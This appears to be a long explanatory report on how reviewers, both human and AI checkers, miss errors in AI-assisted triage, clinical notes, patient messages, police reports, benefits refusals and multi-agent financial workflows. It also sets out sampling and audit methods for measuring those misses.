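Two hypothetical patients have the same kind of heart attack. For the first, the nurse writes "heartburn" but assigns level 2 because the pulse is abnormal. A doctor arrives within ten minutes. The label may sway the doctor, but the doctor can still examine the patient, order a heart tracing and correct the mistake. For the second, the nurse correctly writes "chest pain", but an AI tool recommends level 4 and the nurse accepts it. The patient waits for hours. A doctor then recognises the heart attack at once, but treatment can't restore the heart muscle that died during the wait.

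The first patient's case is a *label error*, which later staff may correct. The second is a *queue error*, which does harm by making the patient wait longer to be seen. A better doctor can reduce the harm from label errors but can do little about a delay that has already happened.

Suppose a department makes 100 label errors and 100 queue errors a year among seriously ill patients. Doctors correct 80% of the label errors, so 20 escape. They recognise every queue error when they see the patient, but by then each patient has waited two hours too long. If every extra hour causes lasting harm to 10% of these patients, about 20 suffer harm. Raising the doctors' catch rate to 90% would stop 10 more label errors from escaping but would prevent none of the harm from queue errors.

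Now suppose a nurse rechecks everyone in the waiting room after half an hour and finds half the queue errors. Those 50 patients wait half an hour too long instead of two hours, so two or three of them suffer harm instead of ten. The total number of patients harmed by queue errors falls from about 20 to 12 or 13. The recheck helps because it happens during the wait. Moving everyone up a level as a precaution would not help, because each patient's place in the queue is relative to everyone else's.

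A misleading label can also make the triage recommendation less urgent than it should be. The tool that Taylor and colleagues tested uses the main complaint as an input, so a nurse who enters "heartburn" may both mislead the doctor and get a less urgent recommendation. Correcting a label also takes time. In the VA study, the labelled patients who had a clot test waited about 15 minutes longer for it, and some diagnoses came only after the visit. A hospital should therefore record whether someone corrected the label and how long the correction took.

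No study has yet followed AI labelling errors through to patient outcomes. Ly and colleagues followed a nurse's label as far as the diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues followed patients through the emergency department, but not beyond it. The chatbot tests used written cases or old records, so their errors affected nobody's care. Comparing death rates with and without an AI tool would not be enough, because it would mix the effects of right and wrong triage levels.

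A hospital group could measure the harm from wrong levels with a withholding test, with safeguards for patients in immediate danger. Suppose the tool recommends too low a level in 2% of visits, and 5% of those patients come to serious harm when nurses don't see the recommendation, compared with 8% when they do. The study would need about 1,060 such patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 106,000 visits in total, which is fewer than Taylor and colleagues had. Auditors would have to identify the wrong recommendations from the arrival records alone. If they knew what had happened to each patient, they might judge a level wrong just because the patient got worse.

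## Drafts and summaries: which errors reviewers miss

A reviewer has more to check in a drafted letter or summary than in a triage level, which is a single value that a nurse can compare with the patient. The letter or summary contains many statements and omits many other facts, and the reviewer often has less information to check it against.

People also look at different documents when they write a decision than when they check one. Suppose an applicant's file at the invented benefits office holds an April payslip for $1,700 and a later letter from the employer saying that the job ended in May. A caseworker who writes the decision from the file has to look for the applicant's income and will probably find both documents, but one who checks an AI draft starts from its figure of $1,700, finds the payslip that supports it and moves on. The draft's figures are all correct, but it leaves out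 the employer's letter, and nothing in the draft shows that the letter is missing.

Reviewers should catch more false statements than omissions, because a false statement gives them something to test. That holds for AI checkers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models judge notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. The researchers had deleted a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. The eight checker designs rated notes with an added or altered fact below an intact version 79–94% of the time. For omissions the figure was 50–63%, and guessing would give 50%.

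In real use, a checker is given one note at a time, with no intact version to compare it with. Under these conditions, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of notes with nothing missing. Checkers did better when they had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but they still found at most 37% of the omissions. The researchers run a checker of this kind commercially, and it too did little better than chance on omissions.

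### Four errors in eighteen patient messages

The evidence on human reviewers is different. In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained seeded errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
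- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, yet 15 of them thought the drafts were safe to use. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft without any edits, which implies that at least four others edited each one but left the error in. An office therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been checked for errors.

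The first two errors are false statements and the other two are omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught both kinds at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third. With only two errors of each kind, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The simulation's omissions also differed from the employer's missing letter, because the physicians could read the symptoms in the patient's message and were trained to recognise what they might mean. The result shows that reviewers can miss both kinds of error even with the relevant material in front of them, but the simulation didn't test omissions from a file that the reviewer never opens.

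Every participant worked from AI drafts, so the simulation also can't show how many of these errors the physicians would have made unaided.

### At work, clinicians ignore most drafts

The physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but clinicians at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that clinicians in live trials used between 12% and 20% of drafts. In one trial the share later rose to 36%, after nurses had joined. Clinicians in that trial used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, whereas 35–45% of physicians in the simulation sent the faulty drafts unedited.

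Ignoring most drafts limits the harm they can do. Suppose 50 drafts in 1,000 contain a serious error. If clinicians use 200 of the drafts, chosen without regard to the errors, they will use about ten faulty ones. At the catch rate in the simulation, about seven errors would reach patients, compared with about 33 if clinicians used every draft. If the drafts improved until only ten in 1,000 contained a serious error, and clinicians responded by using every draft, about seven errors would still reach patients. The live trials mostly used GPT-4, which is long out of date, so clinicians may already be using more drafts than these figures suggest.

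Clinicians also have reasons to rewrite a draft that contains no error. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on about 144,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural hospital system connected with Dartmouth College, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to about 700 other messages. Nobody sent the drafts to patients, so the researchers estimated the editing from how much each draft had in common with the clinician's reply. The best models would have saved clinicians about a quarter of the editing. A reply written by another clinician would have saved about as much (24%), so much of the rewriting probably reflects differences in judgment and preference.

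The lack of questions about symptoms looks more like a true omission. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models with minimal instructions asked in 2%. When the instructions also described the elements of a good reply, the models asked in 26%. Larger current models may ask more often, but a reviewer who reads a fluent answer may not notice that the model should have asked a question instead.

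### Polished prose

Fluent writing may make errors harder to find. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests. Some reviewers saw rough notes, some saw a version that AI had polished, and some saw the polished version labeled "Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

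Reviewers who read the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure than those who read the rough notes. They also spent 62% longer on it, so they weren't simply skimming. The label and the request together removed nearly all of the effect. Managers and people over 45 noticed the flaws about equally often in polished and unpolished text.

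Atlassian's summary gives relative differences but not detection rates, so readers can't tell how many flaws reviewers caught in any version. The experiment also doesn't show whether the request for feedback would have worked without the label. A benefits office could try both on its draft letters at almost no cost, but it should measure the result with seeded errors after a few months, because caseworkers who see "Early Draft" on 8,000 letters a month may stop noticing it.

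### AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Physicians appear to keep much more of these drafts than of drafted messages. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes unedited, though many of those may have needed no changes (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

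The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and information from the visit that was misreported or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About one draft in twenty contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. The physicians were volunteers who knew they were assessing the tool, so the figures describe what attentive reviewers noticed. Physicians in a busy clinic might correct fewer errors.

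*One note in three* (2026), a larger audit by Fox, Markham and colleagues, tested three newer commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes from the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. About 31% of the notes contained at least one error that survived a strict review, in which two AI models tried to refute every suspected error. Excluding invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was about 25%. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The clinician who made the call would know that no examination took place, but a doctor reading the note later might rely on the findings it describes.

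Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit and 54–86% in several others. Much of that gap may come from differences in reviewers' standards. Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample of suspected errors with the same model, confirming 9% under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. TheShare of notes with an omission was closer, at 15% in this audit and 18% at Davis. An office comparing two summarising tools should therefore have the same reviewers assess both, using the same written definition of an omission.

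Counts of products that made errors are even harder to interpret, because they don't show how often each product made them. An Ontario audit tested 20 approved AI scribes on simulated visits, and 17 missed key mental health details in at least one test, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Nine invented information and 12 recorded something incorrectly. C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

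The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that scribe software make clinicians confirm that they have reviewed each note. The province's purchasing agency agreed to examine whether this was feasible. A confirmation might prompt some clinicians to read a note they would have skipped, but it doesn't help them find what the note leaves out.

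### How errors pass into later records

An omission at one stage can become a false statement at the next. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. The interpreter made 20 scripted errors. In one scene, the patient mentioned poor hearing and ringing in one ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. One AI scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems".

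Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of the 20 errors into their notes. They repeated most of the interpreter's omissions (six and seven out of nine) but only one of the four additions. They sometimes recovered details from the original Spanish, such as a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. Twenty errors are too few for reliable rates, but the hearing example shows why a later reader may not suspect a gap. The note reads as if someone had asked about other hearing problems and the patient had none.

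AI systems also read notes that other AI systems have written. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how a doubtful diagnosis spreads this way. In their example, a clinician writes that a cancer's return is unlikely, and mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. An AI summary might then describe the cancer's return as a possibility that doctors are actively considering.

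The researchers planted unsupported possibilities of this kind in old hospital records and had six AI models summarize each patient's stay. The models repeated 6% to 31% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness. They nearly always kept the wording tentative, and the usual scores for summary quality did not detectably change. A clinician on the research team examined some summaries and found seven that repeated a clearly unsupported diagnosis. In five of these, the clinician thought the error would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

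The test used artificial insertions and freely downloadable models, so the rates may differ in a working hospital. But it shows how repeating an error can make it look better supported. A doctor who finds the same possible diagnosis in a note and in the hospital summary may mistake them for two independent opinions, as Adler's caseworker did with the matching dates.

### Police reports and the first draft

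Police officers in the United States use a similar tool, Axon's Draft One, which writes a report from body camera audio. Officers are supposed to correct the draft and add what the audio missed. An Anchorage deputy police chief quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, said that "if they saw something but didn't say it", the camera won't pick it up.

Axon's software can make some of these gaps visible to the officer. A sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* contains prompts such as "INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". But prompts help only with gaps the software is set up to flag. A draft of a routine traffic report may prompt for the reason for a warning but not for the smell of alcohol that the officer noticed and never mentioned aloud.

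There is little evidence on how often these reports contain errors. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, warns that errors in transcribing unclear audio can add to drafting errors. Another Axon product, Form One, fills in names and addresses. Officers in an Indiana town complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when the recording was clear, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). One officer wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes.

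Supervisors can't tell from the writing style which reports need this kind of checking. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, read 80 reports, 20 of which had been written with Draft One. The reviewers identified those 20 no better than chance.

It is also hard to find out afterwards what the officer corrected. Axon told the news site Ars Technica that Draft One follows the usual police practice, in which "only the final, approved report is saved" (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must also record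 who used the tool and which footage it drew on.

If the first draft is kept, an auditor can estimate an officer's catch rate without planting errors. The auditor watches the footage, lists the errors in the draft, and counts how many the officer corrected in the final report. If the draft had ten errors and six remain, the officer caught 40%. The auditor needs the footage because comparing the draft with the final report would show only what the officer changed. The estimate still covers only errors that the footage can reveal. A benefits office could run the same audit if it kept its AI drafts and the files behind them.

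### What a reviewer needs to catch each error

The remedy for a missed error depends on the minimum information a reviewer needs to notice it. Reviewers can notice some errors by reading the draft alone and others only by comparing the draft with the source file. Some errors require knowledge that is in neither.

| What the reviewer needs | Example of a false statement | Example of an omission |
|---|---|---|
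| The draft alone | A drug name replaced by "plant care" | An unfilled prompt for the reason for a traffic warning |
| The source file | A wrong date of birth | An employer's letter saying that a job has ended |
| Knowledge found in neither | Outdated vaccination advice | Something an officer saw but did not say aloud |

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that, working in Dutch, misheard the name of a stomach drug as "plant care." Anyone who reads the note attentively will notice the phrase. More review time, or software that flags out-of-place words, can help catch errors like this.

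Reviewers can't tell that a date of birth is wrong just by looking at it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reported 46 errors among 2,160 recorded items in a test of a scribe that used video as well as sound, and nine of those errors were wrong dates of birth. As in Adler's case, the reviewer needs the original document to catch such an error, preferably next to the statement it supports. The Home Office's asylum summaries made checking harder because they did not show where each point came from.

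For the last group, even a complete file is not enough. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who wrote about constant nausea while taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant, a question that took medical knowledge to think of and that only the patient could answer.

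People soon forget some of this knowledge. The Davis physicians typically assessed their notes about four hours after the visit, when they could still remember what the patient had said. A doctor who reads the same note a year later can't check it against memory. The best reviewer for these errors is therefore someone who was present and checks soon after the event.

An office can sort its known errors by what a reviewer would need to detect them. Suppose the benefits office collects 100 errors from appeals and from auditors who reread whole files. It finds that 10 were visible in the draft, 70 required the file and 20 required a question to the applicant. Caseworkers who see only the draft and its summary can catch at most the first 10, even if the office doubles their six minutes per letter. Putting the file on the screen would let them catch up to 70 more, if they have time to use it.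 To find the other 20, someone would have to contact the applicant before the letter goes out.

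## Finding the cases that no later stage sees

Putting the file on the screen helps only the applicants whose letters reach a caseworker. In the invented benefits office, the sorting system refuses 2,000 people a month before that stage. If it wrongly passes on someone who earns too much, the caseworker may notice the payslips, or an auditor may find the overpayment later. But a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one in the office's data, because no payment starts and no caseworker records a disagreement.

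### Why a screening tool looks more accurate than it is

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A label is the right answer for a case, and an organisation learns it only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that a child welfare agency sees whether a child ends up in foster care only if it investigated the family.

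Suppose 400 of the office's applicants each month are 65 or older and have incomes between $1,500 and $2,000. All of them qualify. The sorting system passes on 340 and refuses the other 60 because the summary understates their ages. Caseworkers review the 340 and confirm that all of them qualify. The office's records therefore show that the system is right about this group 100% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. Reviewing the 340 more carefully would not change the recorded figure.

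The mistake can also pass into the next system. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes what happens when developers train a model on outcomes like these to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance that an applicant with file *X* qualifies. The model instead learns P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among only those applicants whom an earlier decision (*D*) let through. In the office, the training data would contain none of the 60 people, so nothing in it would correct the old error.

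Statistical methods can only partly solve this problem. If the people making the earlier decisions knew things that the data leave out, researchers can often estimate only a range for a tool's accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure by adding two assumptions. Among applicants with similar records, who gets through must be unrelated to who qualifies, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of getting through. A fixed sorting rule violates the second assumption. It refuses everyone whose summary shows an age of 58 and an income of $1,800, so the office cannot learn from similar applicants who got through. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, researchers could use the records of more lenient judges, but the office has only one sorting system.

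### Sampling the discard pile

The remedy is to pick some refusals at random and have someone decide each case again from the original file. Deliberately planted errors can also test a screening system, but a random sample can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Lawyers already do this with documents. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Software sorts the collection, which may run to millions of documents, and nobody reads the ones it sets aside. An *elusion test* estimates the share of relevant documents among those set aside by checking a random sample of them. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II*, published by ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, reports that elusion tests are joining or even displacing older methods. One reason is that when relevant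 documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to include enough of them.

A search can miss a large share of the relevant documents even when few of the discarded documents are relevant. If 1% of 100,000 discarded documents are relevant, the software has missed 1,000. That is a tenth of the relevant documents if the lawyers found 9,000 others, but half if they found only 1,000. A benefits office should therefore report how many people it wrongly refused, as well as the share of its refusals that were wrong.

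Reviewers can distort the result too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists staff turnover, changes in the instructions, and the bias of reviewers who know that every document they see was originally judged irrelevant. An office can reduce that bias by mixing in files that the sorting system sent on and hiding the system's decision on every file. It should also hide the summary, which may otherwise lead the reviewer to read a faint 1958 as 1968, as it did the caseworker.

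Suppose the office samples 300 of its 2,000 refusals and finds no errors. If 1% of all refusals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows for up to 20 wrongful refusals a month. This limit can be quickly estimated by dividing 3 by the sample size. For a sample of 30 with no errors, it would be 10%.

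If 6% of the refusals are wrong, 120 people a month are wrongly refused. A sample of 300 refusals should contain about 18 wrong ones, though by chance it might contain as few as 10 or as many as 26. If it contains 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 9%, or from roughly 80 to 185 people a month. That is precise enough to show that the office has a problem, but not whether a repair has lowered the rate from 6% to 5%.

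Correcting the 18 errors found in the sample still leaves about 102 people wrongly refused. The office helps them only if it acts on what the sample shows. For example, if most of the 18 errors came from faint birth certificates, staff could reopen every refusal that depended on the applicant's age.

The method is harder to use when a stage predicts behaviour. A reviewer can check whether someone was eligible for a benefit from the file, perhaps with a telephone call. But an employer would have to interview a random sample of rejected candidates to learn how good they were, and a child-welfare agency would have to investigate some calls it would otherwise have closed.

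### When to oversample

A simple random sample may include too few of the people most at risk of a wrongful refusal. In the office, a wrong birth year can cause a refusal only if the applicant's income is between $1,500 and $2,000, because anyone with a higher income is over the limit at any age. Suppose 500 of the refusals are in that range and 90 of them are wrong. Among the other 1,500 refusals, 30 are wrong because of mistakes about income. The office could split its sample of 300 evenly between the two groups.

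| Income in the summary | Refusals | Wrongly refused | Expected in a simple sample of 300 | Expected in an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 to $2,000 | 500 | 90 (18%) | 13 or 14 errors in 75 files | 27 errors in 150 files |
| Above $2,000 | 1,500 | 30 (2%) | 4 or 5 errors in 225 files | 3 errors in 150 files |

The even split should find 30 errors in 300 files, or 10% of the sample. Because the sample contains too many files from the first group, the office has to weight each group by its real size to get the overall rate: (500 × 18% + 1,500 × 2%) ÷ 2,000 = 6%. The even split shrinks the margin of error for the first group from about 9 percentage points to 6. It also makes the overall estimate slightly more precise, though it would have made it slightly less precise if the two groups had the same error rate.

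Oversampling makes sense when the office has a specific reason to expect more errors in a group, or when a wrongful refusal would do its members more harm. It also helps with small groups. If 40 of the refused applicants sent translated documents, a simple sample would include about six of them, and the office might do better to read all 40. The office should still sample the groups it considers safe, since it could be wrong about them.

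### What American unemployment offices found

The U.S. Department of Labor tested this kind of sampling on unemployment benefits in five states in 1997 and 1998. Each state drew about 200 refusals of each of three kinds. Investigators went through the records, tried to interview the applicant and contacted employers. They found errors in 16% of refusals for earning too little in the past, 8.7% of refusals over how the applicant had left a job, and 15% of refusals for other reasons, such as not being available for work. In some of these cases, including 13 of the 87 faulty refusals over leaving a job, the refusal was right and only the stated reason was wrong.

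Rereading the file often failed to reveal that a refusal was wrong. For the second and third kinds of refusal, reviewers also scored each case from the agency's records alone. They passed 27 of 81 wrongful refusals of the second kind and 65 of 143 of the third. Their scoring method was designed to judge how well staff had followed the process, which may explain some of the misses. But in nearly 40% of the wrongful refusals over past earnings, the agency's normal procedures could not have revealed the error, often because employers had reported wages wrongly or not at all. An office that samples refusals should therefore telephone the applicants as well as read their files.

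The sampling became a permanent national programme in 2001. Each state now examines 150 refusals of each kind a year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. *Workers Denied*, a brief from the American workers' rights organisation NELP, used the results to calculate that between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper over ten years.

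Those figures may be too low. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the applicant in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the kind of refusal. In the 1990s pilot, investigators tended to find fewer errors when the applicant did not respond, possibly because they accepted a refusal when they had no evidence against it.

An office also has to decide what counts as an error. USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) reports faults in 44.5% of decisions to refuse, stop or suspend food assistance. This measure includes late decisions and unclear letters, so it doesn't mean 44.5% of those households qualified. Counting these procedural faults together with wrong decisions would make it hard to tell whether the office needs to fix its sorting system or its letters.

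### When a person approves each refusal

Instead of sampling, an office could have someone look at every case the software proposes to refuse. Two studies of people working with screening tools give very different impressions of how well this would work.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls to the Allegheny County hotline, some of which had the wrong risk score. The software marked the calls it scored as riskiest for investigation unless a supervisor agreed to close them. Workers sent 66% of the marked calls for investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

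Workers did better with scores that were too low, which could lead them to close a call wrongly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent nearly 60% for investigation when the score understated the risk, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Selective labels limit this evidence too, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers closed.

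In the second study, participants followed the software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes for each set of candidates and saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system.

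Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. For a high-status job, they chose mostly white candidates about 90% of the time when the system recommended only the white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only the two non-white candidates. With milder bias, modelled on real AI systems, participants' choices were about as biased as the recommendations. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

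The evidence each group had probably explains much of the difference. The hotline workers could check a score against the call and the family's records, but the job candidates' résumés contained nothing to contradict the recommendation. A participant who followed it chose a qualified person each time, and the bias became clear only across many choices. A reviewer who handles one case at a time may therefore catch a wrong date but miss a preference between equally good candidates. An employer has to compare how often the tool rejects similar candidates from different groups to find that preference.

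Training and stakes may also matter. The hotline workers made decisions about real children and had learned to do so before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this experience helped, and that showing a score without an explanation may have kept workers looking at the original records. They couldn't test either idea because they were studying past decisions. The hiring participants were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and nobody's job depended on their answers. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference in the experiment, but Wilson and colleagues recommend further studies with professional recruiters.

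A warning about bias may not solve the problem. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The paper itself makes a weaker claim. The order of the tasks had some effect, but no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant.

Some employers don't have even this check. In a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

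### Can appeals replace a sample?

Most offices already hear about some wrongful refusals through appeals, but few people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

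Successful appeals therefore account for about 9% of all refusals. Another 88.5% were not appealed, and the figures don't show how many of those were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

The success rate of appeals is no better a guide, because it varies so much between systems. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 success rates among large insurers of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that independent reviewers in California's workers' compensation system overturned only 10.2% of the treatment refusals they examined that year.

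A successful appeal may mean that the insurer made a mistake, or that the doctor has sent a missing document. Appeal rules also affect the outcome. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage plans to review the first appeal more carefully. In the ACA marketplace, patients have to request an outside review, and in 2024 they did so in only 4% of the cases where the insurer had rejected their first appeal, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

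The unemployment pilot offers a better test of appeals because its investigators had worked out which refusals were wrong. People appealed about 10% of the wrongful refusals. They appealed none of the 144 over past earnings, 24 of the 87 over leaving a job, and 13 of the 151 of the third kind. People were more likely to appeal a wrongful refusal over leaving a job than a correct one (28% against 16%), but for the third kind the difference was small (9% against 7%).

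Appeal outcomes also often conflicted with the investigators' findings. When the data were collected, 50 refusals had been reversed on appeal, and the investigators considered 30 of those refusals correct. The appeal decisions weren't necessarily wrong, since an appeal may bring out new evidence, but an office can't treat every reversal as a screening error.

If 10% of the benefits office's 120 wrongly refused applicants appealed and won, the office would see 12 reversals a month and might put its wrongful refusal rate at 0.6%, a tenth of the true figure. The number of reversals could also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. KFF expects AI tools may help patients appeal, which would produce more reversals even if insurers made no more mistakes.

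The office can make appeals more useful by stating in each refusal letter the facts it relied on. If Adler's income were $1,800, a letter saying only that it was over the limit would give her little reason to suspect a mistake about her age. If the letter gave her birth year as 1968, she could see the error at once. The office could also use appeals like hers to decide which refusals to oversample the following month.

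## Tracing errors through AI agent workflows

When one AI model passes a wrong figure to another, often nobody finds out until the whole task is finished, whereas an applicant who is refused gets a letter and can appeal.

An *AI agent* is a model that chooses its own next action. It might search the web, run a command or fill in a form, then read the result and choose again. The programs it can call are its *tools*. In an *agent workflow*, one or more agents plan a task, divide it up and pass text to one another. Each action can count as a stage, so a single task may contain dozens of handoffs. The record of these actions is a *trace*. The person responsible may read the whole trace, a summary or only the final answer.

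### How a wrong figure becomes an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe four agents that write a financial report about Boeing:

1. A research agent reports that the cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion. The true figure is $63.1 billion.
2. An analysis agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year.
3. A writing agent puts both numbers into a sentence about "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions.
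4. A reviewing agent, which cannot see the company's filings, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

After the first step, anyone with the filing can correct the error by looking up one number. After the second, they also have to redo a calculation. After the third, even if they correct both numbers, the report still contains an explanation for a rise that may not have happened as described. The reviewing agent can only check the report for internal consistency, much as Adler's caseworker compared the draft with the summary.

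### The experiment with 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar tested how often this happens, using 140 questions about real company filings. After the research agent finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total, changing amounts of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

The first test measured how easy the errors were to detect at each stage. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings. It detected 72.0% of the errors in the research agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A simple program that had the reference answers detected 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively.

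Some of that decline may come from agents leaving out many figures when they turn notes into a report. In a later test without checks, about 39% of the wrong figures did not appear in the final text. Nobody can detect a wrong figure that was left out, but it also does less harm, unless a calculation based on it remains.

The main test compared a workflow with no checks, one with a check on the final report, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was again a program with reference answers. At a handoff, it attached a correction for the next agent to use.

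| | No checks | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

Checks at the first, second and third handoffs caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, respectively. Singh and Pawar conclude that an organisation should check the first handoff before any other, and that the third check is hardly worth doing.

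Those percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including those already gone. A catch rate should be a share of only the errors still present, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of it.

| Check | Wrong figures still present | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the research agent | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| After the analysis agent | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
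| After the writing agent | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

By this calculation, the second check was almost as effective as the first, and the main drop in effectiveness came after the writing agent turned the numbers into prose. The third check caught few errors partly because few remained.

Errors that were caught also weren't always corrected. The first check flagged 261 wrong figures, but at least 158 of them still appeared in the analysis agent's output. Most of the reduction came a stage later, after the writing agent, where wrong figures remained in 24.6% of cases, compared with 65.9% in the version without checks. That reduction might be a delayed effect of the first check or an effect of the second. No version of the workflow had only the first check, so the experiment can't show how much that check would achieve alone.

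The checks may also have made the reports less coherent. An evaluator without access to the filings scored the reports for internal consistency on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.93 with checks at every handoff and 4.44 with the end check. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it. However, part of the difference in scores is probably chance, because reports without any checks scored 4.16 and the end check changed nothing, so it could not have improved on them.

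### Does the experiment show that early checks are better?

The comparison between 16.2% and 58.4% is biased against late checks. The end check could detect errors but could not correct them or send a report back, so its result was bound to be close to that of the workflow with no checks. In the first test, the program with reference answers still detected 67.1% of the errors in the final report. An end check that could send those reports back might have removed many of these errors.

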